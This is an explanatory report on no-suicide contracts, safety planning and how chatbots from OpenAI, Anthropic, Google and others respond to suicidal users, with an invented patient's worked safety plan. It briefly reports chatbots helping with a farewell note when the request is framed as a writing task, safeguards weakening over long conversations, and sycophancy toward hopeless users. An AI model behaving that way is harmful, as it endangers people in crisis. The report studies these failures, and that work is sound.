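# No-suicide contracts, safety planning and how chatbots should respond to suicidal users

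## What is a suicidal crisis, and how do chatbots respond to one now?

Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or look up a crisis line for another country in the Find a Helpline directory. If the danger is immediate, they can call the local emergency number.

For decades clinicians asked suicidal patients to promise, aloud or in writing, that they would not try to kill themselves. Psychiatry has largely replaced this promise, called a no-suicide contract, with the safety plan, a short written list, in the patient's own words, of warning signs, ways of coping, and people and services to turn to in a crisis. Like those clinicians, the companies behind the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini must now decide how to respond when someone says they want to die. Most of these companies did not set out to offer mental health care, but people use their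 chatbots for it, including up to one in eight adolescents in the United States.

### Thoughts, intent and crisis

Suicidal ideation is any thought of wanting to die or of killing oneself, from a passing wish to a plan that the person means to carry out. Clinicians call it passive when someone wishes to be dead but has no thought of acting, and active when they think of killing themselves. Intent is how far the person means to act, and it can be low even when the thoughts are frequent and detailed. A suicide attempt is a potentially harmful act that a person directs at themselves with at least some intent to die, whether or not it injures them. Self-harm without that intent is distinct and is often a way of relieving emotional pain, but people who do it are at higher risk of suicide later.

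A suicidal crisis is a period, often short, in which the urge to act on suicidal thoughts is strong. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, stress that a person can move toward crisis and back toward stability within one conversation. A chatbot's judgement that was right at the fifth message may therefore be wrong by the fiftieth, and software that weighs each message by itself will miss a slow change. When the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media tested leading chatbots with simulated teenagers in 2025, it found that replies to explicit statements had improved, but that the chatbots often missed signs that built up gradually.

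Nobody can predict well who will act on suicidal thoughts. Clinicians use structured interviews such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to describe severity in common terms, and they give most weight to past attempts and self-injury, the strongest predictors they have. But Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated as a rule of thumb that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some people whom clinicians rate as low-risk, meanwhile, act soon afterwards on thoughts they never voiced. A wrong "high-risk" label can also put someone who is no longer in acute distress into hospital against their will.

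A chatbot usually has less information than a clinician because it can see what the user writes but seldom knows their history. A sensible design therefore cannot depend on identifying the few users who will act on suicidal thoughts. The reply has to help those users and also be tolerable to the far larger number who will not act.

### How many users raise suicide

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This is the figure most writers quote. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated at the time that it amounted to about 1.2 million people a week, because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs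 of suicidal ideation or intent.

ChatGPT has grown since. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and by September 2026 it was claiming over 1 billion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the share has stayed at 0.15%, that makes about 1.5 million people a week. However, OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users changed.

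The 0.15% figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it may also miss users who hint at suicide, or who wish to be dead but have no plan. Platformer, citing the National Alliance on Mental Illness, reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but the gap suggests that the 0.15% includes only a small part of the suicidal thinking among ChatGPT's users. Neither figure shows whether chatbots make such thoughts more or less common.

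### What produces the reply

When a user writes about suicide, the response on the screen comes from three parts that work somewhat separately.

The first is the trained model, which writes the text. OpenAI says its staff write guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and outside clinicians check them. Clinicians also write ideal answers and rate the model's own. OpenAI then trains the model further towards the preferred behaviour and measures again. More than 170 clinicians took part in the 2025 round. When several of them rated the same reply, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, so the model had no settled professional answer to learn for roughly a quarter of replies.

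The second part is a classifier, a smaller AI model that scans the conversation and flags it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses one on Claude.ai to detect possible suicidal ideation and fiction about suicide or self-harm. According to Anthropic's written protocol, it also detects users asking how to help somebody else. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner with crisis resources appears. Claude does not produce the banner, and once shown, it does not reappear for about two hours.

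The classifier's threshold is hard to set because few users have suicidal plans. As an illustration with invented error rates, a classifier might catch 90% of users with real suicidal plans and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people, and the classifier would find 1,350 of them. It would also flag about 9,985 others, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. These false flags do little harm if a flag only shows a banner that the user can dismiss, and Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. They do much more harm if a flag ends the conversation or sends a message to a relative. A higher threshold would reduce false flags but miss more users at risk. OpenAI has traced some of its failures to block harmful content to classifiers that underestimated the content's severity.

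The third part is company policy, which defines what counts as a warning sign, what a flag triggers and which requests the model should refuse. A flag might trigger a banner, a switch to a more cautious model, a review by staff or an alert to another person.

These parts don't always work together. A banner may appear above a reply that simply continues a dark short story, and a developer who builds an app on a company's model may get the model without the banner. The reply itself seems to depend mostly on the model's training. In August 2026 the AI evaluation group Transluce compared the models that developers rent with the chatbot apps that the public uses, and found that, apart from resource banners, the apps were not generally safer. Trained safeguards also tend to weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2025 and then reported that its newer models stayed over 95%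 reliable in long conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty.

### How five companies design theirs

Saltz and Leibowicz collected the main companies' public policies in February 2026. Nearly all pointed users to crisis resources. The companies differed widely over what else the chatbot should do, as the sample replies in the primer show. One reply began with a crisis number, then listed other services and the kinds of people the user might talk to. Another contained only an apology, a refusal and a single link.

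OpenAI's approach is at the interventionist end of the range. ChatGPT expresses sympathy, suggests grounding exercises (simple tasks that direct attention to the senses, such as naming five things one can see) and urges users to seek human help. It refuses to give instructions for self-harm, and the app shows local helplines. In early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it did not refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

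Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name one other adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If the monitoring system then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers aims to review the case in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without a transcript. The feature works only if the user has set it up beforehand, and Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may be difficult for someone in crisis.

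Parents of teenagers with linked accounts can receive similar alerts, which OpenAI extended to cover eating disorders in August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts when its testers discussed suicidal thoughts and other dangers on more than a dozen new linked accounts. OpenAI said that linking can take hours to take effect and that most of the tests were probably over by then. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough.

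Anthropic leaves it to the user to contact outside help. Claude's banner offers helplines from ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of them. Anthropic has also added a second link, which the primer doesn't mention. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, it opens a free, anonymous tool from the nonprofit Koko that helps a user write a safety plan in about five minutes. Neither ThroughLine's helplines nor Koko receive anything the user told Claude. Anthropic also tests its models for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says, which is dangerous when the user says there is no hope.

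For the other three companies the primer's entries describe February 2026, and their products may have moved on.

- **Google** had the most restrictive design. When its filters rated a prompt to Gemini as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, the reply redirected the user to crisis resources and did not continue the conversation.
- **Meta**'s entry concerns Llama, the model it releases to outside developers, and not its own Meta AI app. Meta supplies a classifier called Llama Guard with a category for suicide and self-harm, and each developer decides whether to switch it on.
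- **xAI** classed self-harm as a "critical harm" and barred its chatbot Grok from promoting it. Grok shared crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently.

### Seven behaviours, and two kinds of evidence

Between them, these designs and the older clinical practice give seven things that a chatbot might do when a user is suicidal:

- ask the user for a promise not to attempt suicide, as clinicians once did with the no-suicide contract;
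- make a promise of its own, for instance that it will always be there;
- refuse, either by declining one request or with a hard stop, which ends the conversation and leaves only a crisis-line message;
- refer the user to a crisis line or a professional, by giving a number or by a warm handoff, in which the first helper connects the person to the next one;
- alert someone else, such as a parent or a chosen friend;
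- go on talking;
- help the user write a safety plan.

Direct evidence about any of these would come from a study that measured whether chatbot users' urge to act faded, whether they reached a helpline, and whether they later attempted suicide. Most of the existing evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns the same help from another source, such as a trial of safety plans that clinicians wrote with their patients. Such a trial can show that the plans work when clinicians deliver them, but not how much of the benefit came from the clinician.

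Other indirect studies rate what chatbots write. In one of the largest, Transluce ran over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they steered users towards human support much more often than older ones did. Some would still help with a farewell note when the user presented it as a writing task. The study is good evidence about the replies, and the experts regarded half of the 14 behaviours as having a well-understood effect on people in crisis. But because the users were simulated, the study did not measure how the replies affect real people.

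OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update cut undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual ChatGPT traffic. Although the data came from real users, this is only indirect evidence of how the update affected them, because the estimate is based on ratings of the replies and doesn't include how the people who received them fared.

Direct evidence can be weak as well. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where ChatGPT suggested a break. This measures what users did, but without a comparable group who saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway. Suicide is harder to study than breaks because it is so rare. At Litman's rate, thirty or forty of a thousand high-risk users would die by suicide over two years, too few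 to detect anything but a very large difference between two chatbot designs. Researchers therefore have to follow very large groups or count something more common, such as attempts, distress or calls to a helpline.

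## What were no-suicide contracts, and why did psychiatry give them up?

The no-suicide contract began as a way of measuring risk. *No-Suicide Decisions* (Drye, Goulding and Goulding, 1973) described a quick method for a patient and clinician to assess together how much danger the patient was in. The patient stated how long they were willing to stay alive. Drye and the Gouldings called this a decision, as distinct from a promise to the person asking.

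Goin (2003) described how a no-suicide contract worked in *The "Suicide-Prevention Contract"*, a column she wrote as president of the American Psychiatric Association (APA). The clinician first asked about self-destructive thoughts and fantasies. The patient then considered the statement "No matter what happens, I will not kill myself accidentally or on purpose ...". A patient who could not fully agree said what change would make the statement acceptable, such as limiting it to two weeks or an hour. A patient who could answer only for the next hour clearly needed immediate help. The questions also kept psychiatrists from avoiding a subject that many find hard to raise.

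Roberts's *No-suicide contracts*, a commentary for psychiatrists, reports that Drye and the Gouldings chose "I will" over "I promise" because a promise sounded to them like a child's empty reply to a demanding parent. Other writers have linked the method to transactional analysis, a school of therapy based on the idea that people act from a parent, adult or child state of mind. In that theory, a patient who decides to stay alive moves into the adult state, but one who promises because a clinician insists may move away from it.

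The evidence for the method was weak from the start. Drye and the Gouldings reported no suicides among roughly 600 patients, but they barely described who the patients were. They also asked 31 counsellors about 266 seriously suicidal patients. The counsellors recalled 20 suicides or serious attempts where they had not used the method and 4 where they had, but these counts mean little without the number of patients in each group. Drye later wrote in *No Suicide Decision* (2005) that clinicians had used the procedure internationally for more than 30 years with only four reported deaths. He did not say how many patients that covered, and he may not have heard about every death.

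### From a question to a form

In the same letter, Drye insisted that his procedure "is not a contract" and agreed with a colleague's warnings against contracts. By then, contracts had long been more widely used than his original procedure. Drye had treated a patient's agreement as information, but many clinicians had kept the statement, dropped the questions around it, and made agreement the goal.

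No-suicide contracts never had a standard form. Rudd, Mandrusiak and Joiner (2006), in *The case against no-suicide contracts*, found that the agreements went by many names and could be spoken or written. The patient typically agreed not to harm or kill themselves for a stated period, and the agreement included steps to take if they felt unable to keep to it. Some versions also listed the responsibilities of patient and clinician.

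The settings in which clinicians used the contracts also changed. Hoffman (2013) points out in *Contracting for Safety* that Drye's patients had a long-standing relationship with the clinician. Hoffman, who advised Pennsylvania hospitals on patient safety, found facilities using contracts on inpatient wards, in drug and alcohol units and in emergency departments, where staff often meet the patient for the first time. In *No-Suicide Contracts as a Suicide Prevention Strategy*, Kroll (2007) describes wards where patients signed a contract on admission, along with the laundry list, the smoking policy and the meal schedule. Stays of three to seven days then left little time for a relationship to form.

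Kroll also describes a rural crisis line whose counsellors could not end a call about suicide until the caller promised not to attempt it. One caller, who had never posed a serious risk of suicide, began to ring three or four evenings a week and would withhold the promise for an hour or two. The rule let the caller prolong each call and kept the counsellor from agreeing to something more useful, such as a short call at a fixed time each evening.

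Schools also adopted no-suicide contracts. In 2002 the National Association of School Psychologists told American school staff that contracts "have been shown to be effective in preventing youth suicide", without citing any research. If a student refused to sign, staff were to treat the risk as high and supervise the student until a parent could take over. Hansen, Heath and colleagues found the advice still on the association's website about a decade later (*No-Suicide Contracts with Suicidal Youth*, 2012).

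Some clinicians came under pressure to use contracts, whatever their own views. The Minnesota Board of Psychology censured a psychologist for failing to get one from a patient who had threatened suicide but made no attempt. Kroll wondered what standard the board was applying, so he asked the state's psychiatrists about their own practice.

### What happened to patients who agreed

For a survey published in 2000, Kroll sent a postcard questionnaire to 514 psychiatrists, and 267 replied. Of these, 152 (57%) used no-suicide contracts. Of those who used them, 62 (41%) had had a patient who died by suicide or made a serious attempt after agreeing to one. Critics of contracts have quoted the 41% figure ever since.

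This figure shows that people who make the promise can still attempt suicide, but not how often they do, because it counts psychiatrists, not patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each psychiatrist had obtained contracts from 100 patients over a career and that one patient in 200 later died by suicide or made a serious attempt. About 39% of the psychiatrists would then have had at least one such patient. Consistent with this, Kroll found that more experienced psychiatrists used contracts less but were more likely to report a death or serious attempt, probably because they had treated suicidal patients for longer. He also had no comparable figure for psychiatrists who didn't use contracts.

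Drew (2001) came closer to a comparison in *Self-harm behavior and no-suicide contracting in psychiatric inpatient settings*, which reviewed about 650 records from six and a half months on the adult psychiatric units of two Ohio hospitals. Thirty-one patients (4.8%) harmed themselves, and about half of those had expressed suicidal intent. The odds of self-harm were more than seven times as high among patients with contracts as among those without, in an analysis that accounted for how tightly staff had restricted each patient.

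Drew thought it likely that staff had asked for contracts from the patients who worried them most, and she did not conclude that contracts cause self-harm. Her earlier survey of 84 Ohio hospitals, *No-Suicide Contracts to Prevent Suicidal Behavior in Inpatient Psychiatric Settings* (1999), supports this explanation. She found that staff generally negotiated a contract after a patient had voiced suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves or attempted suicide.

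A hypothetical ward shows how strong this effect can be. Of its 1,000 patients, 200 are at high risk and 10% of them will harm themselves. The other 800 are at low risk, and 1% of them will. Staff get contracts from 80% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the low-risk ones, and the contracts have no effect. Among the 240 patients with contracts, about 17 harm themselves, or 7%. Among the 760 without, about 11 do, or 1.5%. Contracts appear to increase the risk almost fivefold, but only because most of the patients who signed them were already at high risk. Even if contracts halved every signer's risk, signers would still harm themselves more than twice as often as everyone else. Drew's result is therefore compatible with contracts that harm, do nothing or help.

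About 65% of the patients who harmed themselves in Drew's study had no-suicide contracts. That is not the share of contracts that patients broke, and over 95% of the patients in the study did not harm themselves. Yet Rudd and colleagues cite Drew when they write that patients break these agreements more often than they keep them. *The Case Against No-Suicide Contracts* (2013), on the website Speaking of Suicide, gives what appears to be the same figure as a share of people who attempted suicide, although only half of Drew's self-harming patients had expressed any intent to die.

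In a 1997 Canadian study of more than 600 calls to suicide prevention centres, Mishara and Daigle reported that callers kept 54% of the agreements they made. But the agreements included a follow-up call, and the researchers counted an agreement as kept only if that call took place. They did not know how many of the other callers had stayed safe.

One study points in favour of contracts. Jones and colleagues counted seven incidents of suicidal behaviour at a Utah psychiatric unit for children and adolescents in the two and a half years before it introduced a contracting system, and one in the three and a half years after. But the numbers are tiny, the study had no comparison unit, and the system involved much more than promises. Adolescents could write their own contracts, younger children earned looser precautions through their behaviour, and staff monitored them all throughout.

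Reviewers of such studies reached much the same conclusion. Lewis's 2007 review, as Roberts summarises it, found no data showing that contracts work and some suggesting that they might do harm. McMyler and Pryjmachuk (2008), in *Do 'no-suicide' contracts work?*, reviewed 23 publications, only ten of which reported empirical research, and judged contracts "at best, ineffective and, at worst, harmful". "Ineffective" is easier to defend than "harmful", because the main sign of harm in the data is the kind of association Drew found. Garvey and colleagues (2009), quoted by Hansen and colleagues, concluded that support for contracts was "very limited" in any population and especially in adolescents.

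Later research has not supplied the missing evidence. Stallman and Allen, in *Acute suicide prevention*, searched the literature up to December 2020 for trials of six ways of responding to acute suicidality, including contracts and safety plans. They found five randomised trials and judged that none met their inclusion criteria. By that strict standard, the safety plan was as unproven as the contract it had replaced. Bryan's 2017 trial compared a contract with a crisis response plan, but it had no group that received neither, so it could not show whether a contract is better than nothing.

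### The arguments against contracts

Many clinical practices are untested, so a lack of evidence would not by itself have turned psychiatrists against contracts. Critics also argued, with good reasons but few measurements, that contracts could do harm.

Goin mainly feared that a signed promise would falsely reassure psychiatrists, who might then watch the patient less closely and so increase the danger. A promise is weak evidence that a patient is safe. Kroll points out that someone who fully intends to die may agree so that nobody interferes, while someone in little danger may refuse out of anger or to test the relationship. Hoffman found 44 incident reports from Pennsylvania facilities between 2004 and 2012 that mentioned contracting for safety, and in eight of them the patient had agreed and then harmed themselves. These figures don't give a failure rate, because facilities file such reports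 when something has gone wrong.

None of these studies measured whether clinicians became less watchful. In Kroll's survey, 23% of the psychiatrists who used contracts did not believe they helped, so the contracts can't have reassured them much. In one American court case, a patient's willingness to contract for safety reassured an insurer. A clinician had admitted the patient as a serious suicide risk, but the insurer refused to pay for the stay, partly because of that willingness. The courts sided with the patient.

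Another objection is that patients may agree under pressure. Clinicians often have the legal power to keep a suicidal patient in hospital against their will, so the two do not negotiate as equals. In some places, patients who promised to stay safe at home could leave, while those who would not promise faced admission. Anyone who wanted to leave therefore had a reason to agree, whatever they felt. Miller and colleagues, quoted by Roberts, warned that such contracts could become "thoughtless, unrealistic, irrelevant, cynical, punitive, or coercive". McMyler and Pryjmachuk add that demanding a contract restricts a person's choices when they may already be struggling for control. It is not known how many patients sign because they could be detained.

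A promise may also make patients less honest later. Speaking of Suicide says that some patients who attempt suicide after promising not to will hide the attempt because they expect the therapist to be angry. *Safety Planning* (Schuster, Jones and Qadri, 2021) says that patients may also conceal a wish to die for fear of disappointing the clinician. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and concealment is hard to measure. But because clinicians rely heavily on knowing about past attempts, even a small increase in concealment could do more harm than the promise does good.

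Many clinicians recorded contracts because they believed it would help in a lawsuit. The evidence on this is a handful of court decisions, which give contracts little weight. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts cleared a psychiatrist whose patient had died by suicide. The patient had agreed to call the psychiatrist when suicidal, but the psychiatrist had also kept in frequent contact and reassessed the risk, which seems to have counted for more. In 2007 a New York court overturned a verdict that rested on a patient's hesitation when asked to contract for safety. The same year, a Florida jury found a doctor and a hospital negligent in the case of a patient who had gone home under a contract for safety. When the suicidal thoughts returned, the family brought the patient back as agreed, but the hospital refused admission. An expert witness implied that the contract had increased the hospital's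 responsibility.

Resnick, in advice to psychiatrists on MDedge, warns that juries are quick to think a doctor unwise for relying on a no-suicide contract. But the Minnesota psychologist got into trouble for not having one, so a clinician of that period could reasonably have felt at risk with or without a contract.

Finally, no-suicide contracts are lopsided. The patient gives up an option that may feel like their last means of control, while the clinician offers only the treatment they already owed. Miller argued in 1999 that patients gain nothing more by signing and may feel they are being asked to free the clinician from blame. In a study of crisis teams that Hoffman cites, some nurses did use contracts to protect themselves from liability, and also to make up for scarce services. Contracts that also bind the clinician, for instance to answer the phone at night, are less lopsided.

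Even the practitioners who used these agreements saw risks in them. In *No-suicide contracts, no-suicide agreements, and no-suicide assurances*, Edwards and Sachmann (2010) surveyed 420 doctors, nurses and other mental health staff and found several ways the agreements might harm patients or staff. Only 31% of those who received the questionnaire answered it, and it recorded clinicians' experience rather than patients' outcomes.

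### What can be said for asking

Kroll gave many reasons to distrust contracts but declined to say that clinicians should never use one. He thought that within a trusting relationship, a patient who refuses a contract may be telling the clinician how serious things are while there is still time to act. This is close to what Drye intended. Someone who says "I can promise until Friday, but not after" has revealed that part of them wants to live and which day the clinician should ask about. But the benefit comes from the conversation, and McMyler and Pryjmachuk argued that clinicians can get the same information by interviewing and observing the patient.

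Roberts defends asking patients for a commitment. Her example is a retired man with depression and a detailed suicide plan, who agreed to contact his psychiatrist, his wife or the emergency services if his thoughts grew worse. He stayed out of hospital, and his suicidal thoughts faded as therapy and medication continued. One case can't show what the agreement contributed. Roberts also points to dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves, which makes heavy use of commitments. But those commitments are part of a long treatment, and a therapist helps the patient keep them.

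The counsellor Rosenthal (2015) defends the contracts more bluntly in *Statistics Don't Lie...Except When They Do*. He has heard of many people whom a simple contract seemed to save, and he thinks saving one life is enough to justify using them. He accepts that safety plans may be better but says a hotline worker doesn't always have time for one. His point about time is fair, but his cases can't show whether contracts save lives, because nobody knows what those people would have done if the counsellor had listened just as closely without asking for a promise.

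Patients have given mixed opinions of no-suicide contracts. Davis and colleagues asked 135 people who were in hospital with suicidal thoughts, and most rated the agreements positively, though those who had attempted suicide several times found them less helpful. In Bartlett (2006), 66 outpatients with past suicidal thoughts or behaviour rated 22 ways of helping, and the no-suicide contract came last. These results are compatible, because a person may be glad that someone cared enough to ask and still think that almost any other help would have been more useful. Buelow and Range found this pattern among college students, 82% of whom recommended using a contract even though the students ranked it lowest among the things likely to prevent a suicide.

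### A commitment to treatment instead

Rudd, Mandrusiak and Joiner wanted to keep the patient's commitment but drop the promise not to attempt suicide. They found it hard to imagine asking a patient they had met once or twice to rule out suicide for good, before treatment had relieved any of the pain. Their commitment to treatment statement does not mention giving up suicide. Instead, the patient commits to living by taking part in treatment, speaking openly about it, including about suicide, and using emergency services in a crisis. Around the middle of treatment, when the patient has had some relief and learned some ways to get through a crisis, therapist and patient return to the question of whether suicide is an option.

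The clinician writes the statement by hand, ideally in the first session, because a printed form might seem like paperwork to the patient. In Rudd and colleagues' sample, the patient agrees to attend sessions, set goals, voice feelings, especially negative ones, do homework, take medication as prescribed and try new behaviours. The patient also agrees to tell the clinician if treatment doesn't seem to be working. The statement lasts three months, after which the clinician and patient revise it. A relative often signs as a witness, and so learns how serious the risk is and what the plan will be. The statement comes with a crisis response plan, a card listing the steps to take when suicidal thoughts become urgent.

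This deals with several of the objections. A patient whose suicidal thoughts return has not broken the agreement, and can keep it by telling the therapist about them. The card also gives the patient something to do, which a promise alone did not. The statement deals less well with the objection that contracts were one-sided. Rudd and colleagues define it as setting out the obligations of both patient and therapist, but the sample lists eight commitments by the patient and none by the therapist. Kroll liked the idea but thought it too formal for some psychiatrists and best suited to cognitive behavioural therapy, where it originated.

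In 2006, Rudd and colleagues argued against no-suicide contracts because of the lack of evidence for them, but no trial had tested their proposed replacement either. They hypothesized that it might reduce hopelessness, improve the use of crisis services and lead to fewer deaths, and left these hypotheses for others to study.

### Official advice and present use

Professional bodies moved away from contracts gradually. In its 2003 guideline, which Goin quotes, the APA did not forbid them, but it told psychiatrists not to let a contract replace a careful assessment or decide whether a patient could go home. It advised against contracts for patients who were agitated, psychotic, impulsive or intoxicated. It also advised against them in emergency departments and with newly admitted patients, because a contract depends on an established relationship. These exceptions covered most of the places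 where contracts had spread.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, was firmer in *Detecting and treating suicide ideation in all settings* (2016). It told staff to write a safety plan with every patient who had suicidal thoughts. It added that such a plan is not a no-suicide contract, which experts in suicide prevention do not recommend.

Practice changed more slowly than the advice, but it is hard to say by how much because each survey counted something slightly different. *Health Professionals Facing Suicidal Patients* (Rothes and Henriques, 2018) adds Portuguese figures to the earlier surveys.

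| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Drew, 1999 | 84 Ohio hospitals | 79% used contracts |
| Kroll, 2000 | 267 Minnesota psychiatrists | 57% used contracts |
| Edwards and Sachmann, 2010 | 420 mental health practitioners | 85% had used spoken assurances, 76% spoken agreements, 37% written contracts |
| Hansen and colleagues, 2012 | 229 professionals working with young people in Utah | Half had used contracts |
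| Rothes and Henriques, 2018 | 239 Portuguese psychologists, psychiatrists and general practitioners | 22% were likely to use a written contract after a recent attempt |

The Portuguese figure may be low because the use of contracts has declined, because practice differs between countries, or because the figure covers only written contracts, and clinicians have always used spoken promises more. The Utah figure may be too high because the questionnaire gave "safety plan" as another name for a no-suicide contract, so some of those who said yes may have been using safety plans, as the experts now advise. Only eight of the 229 knew of a formal written policy on contracts where they worked.

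Recent evidence is scarcer. The review *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* (2022) reports that nurses on psychiatric wards still use contracts widely, but its figure is the 79% from Ohio, which was by then more than twenty years old. Garbacka and Bzowska (2024) also report in *Suicide planning type interventions as an evidence based alternative for no-suicide contracts* that some professionals still use them, but don't say how many.

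Schuster and colleagues write that safety planning has largely replaced the contract. That is true of the advice clinicians receive, but less certain of hospital practice. *Evaluating the Prevalence of Four Recommended Practices for Suicide Prevention* surveyed hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. Of the 346 that replied, 212 (61%) had introduced formal safety planning for patients going home, but only 41 of those included all the key components of a plan.

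## What is a safety plan, and how is it made?

In a safety plan, the patient and a clinician write down what the patient will do when suicidal thoughts return, whereas in a no-suicide contract the patient only promises not to attempt suicide. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Jobes and Chalker, 2019) and *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2017) both draw this contrast. It matters most when the thoughts return. The patient may then feel close to breaking a contract, but a safety plan is meant to be used at that point.

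The best-known version is the Safety Planning Intervention (SPI), developed by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. They first used safety plans to protect high-risk patients during trials of longer treatments, and later developed them into an intervention that takes a single session of 20 to 45 minutes. In *Safety Planning Intervention*, Stanley and Brown (2012) explain why emergency departments needed it. Staff usually assessed suicidal patients and gave a referral to those who did not need a hospital bed. But in the studies they cite, between 11% and 50% of people who had attempted suicide refused outpatient treatment or soon dropped out, so the emergency visit might be the only chance to offer them help.

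### The patient's story

The session follows a risk assessment and starts with the patient's account of a recent crisis. The clinician asks what happened before, during and after it, and what the patient thought, felt and did at each point. This account usually reveals the patient's warning signs and things that helped. Telling the story also builds trust. Bryan (2018), in *Crisis Response Planning for Suicidal Patients*, reports that clinicians who asked for the story received higher empathy ratings than those who ran a conventional interview.

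The clinician then sketches a curve of suicidal risk that rises, peaks and falls, and explains that the plan is for getting through the peak. *Pre-implementation adaptation of suicide safety planning intervention using peer support* describes preparing veterans to make plans with other veterans. It lists the story and the curve among the parts that peers must not leave out, and it rules out making a plan with someone who is intoxicated or can't think through problems at the time.

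Ruth, an invented patient, is a 41-year-old warehouse worker who comes to an emergency department the morning after she nearly acted on suicidal thoughts. She describes weeks of back pain and poor sleep, unpaid bills, and a quarrel with her brother. She had stopped answering messages three days earlier. At two in the morning she was at the kitchen table adding up her debts and thinking "I can't fix this". Then Denise, a night-shift colleague, rang to ask about swapping shifts. They talked for half an hour, and the urge eased.

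### The six steps

**Warning signs.** The clinician asks Ruth how she will know when to use the plan. A sign can be a thought, image, mood, situation or something she does. Ruth says "feeling low", but she feels low most days, so she couldn't use that to judge when to act. Sitting up with the bills after one in the morning is a sign she can notice.

**Coping alone.** Ruth now lists things she can do by herself to take her mind off the suicidal thoughts, even briefly. They don't have to solve anything. In *Safety Plan Treatment Manual to Reduce Suicide Risk*, written for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Stanley and Brown (2008) tell the clinician to ask how likely the patient is to manage each activity in a crisis, and what might get in the way. Ruth suggests a walk, but admits she would never go out at two in the morning in January. She settles on a shower and a podcast. The manual's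 examples include going online, but Ruth leaves that off her list because she would end up opening her bank's app.

**People and places that distract.** If the urge hasn't eased, Ruth seeks company, and she doesn't have to mention suicide. The clinician asks for several names and places in case someone doesn't answer or a place is closed. The clinician also steers her away from places where people drink.

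**People to ask for help.** At this step, Ruth would tell someone that she is in crisis. Someone whose company she enjoys may not be helpful in a crisis, so the clinician asks how each person might react and whether they could make things worse. Ruth's brother makes her laugh but panics at bad news, so he belongs in the previous step. Denise is calmer, so she belongs here. Ideally, one of these people sees the plan in advance. A patient who has nobody to name can leave the step blank. For teenagers, *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (Foster, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing trusted adults, such as a parent, teacher or coach.

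**Professionals and crisis lines.** The clinician writes down the names, phone numbers and opening hours of professionals and crisis services, including one that answers at night, and the address of an emergency department. Many patients hesitate to call because they fear being kept in hospital. The clinician asks Ruth what she expects to happen if she calls, talks through her worries, and lists only services she is willing to contact.

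**Means safety.** Finally, they agree on how to put time or distance between Ruth and anything she might use to harm herself. Stanley and Brown leave this step until last because patients may be more willing to discuss it once they have seen other ways to cope with a crisis. Someone else should move and store the most dangerous items so that the patient doesn't have to handle them. The plan can include an end date. Stanley and Brown warn that this step cannot guarantee safety.

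The clinician then goes through the plan with Ruth and asks which parts seem most useful, how likely she is to use it, and what might stop her. If there is time, they rehearse by having Ruth imagine a bad night, say where she would find the plan and talk through each step. She keeps the original, and a copy goes into her records. Some patients dislike the name "safety plan", and the manual allows "Plan B" instead. After each use, patient and clinician review the plan and replace whatever didn't help.

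| Step | Ruth's first answer | What she writes on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Feeling low | Up after 1 a.m. adding up bills; thinking "I can't fix this"; not answering messages |
| Coping alone | Keep busy | Hot shower; football podcast in the living room, bills left in the kitchen; back stretches from the physio |
| People and places that distract | Friends | Ring my brother about the match (before midnight); all-night diner on Fifth Street |
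| People to ask for help | Family | Denise, on her mobile, any hour; Aunt Carol, on her landline |
| Professionals and crisis lines | The doctor | Clinic number, weekdays 9 to 5; 988, call or text, any hour; City Hospital emergency department, with its address |
| Means safety | I'll be careful | Denise collects what we talked about today and keeps it until 1 March |

Ruth could not act on most of her first answers without making further decisions. To use the answer "friends", for instance, she would have to work out which friend to contact, whether they were awake and what to say.

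Asking Ruth how likely she is to follow a step also takes the place of asking her for a promise. When she says she probably won't go for a walk, the clinician changes the plan. This is close to Drye's original method, in which clinicians treated a patient's doubts as information.

### The order and the wording

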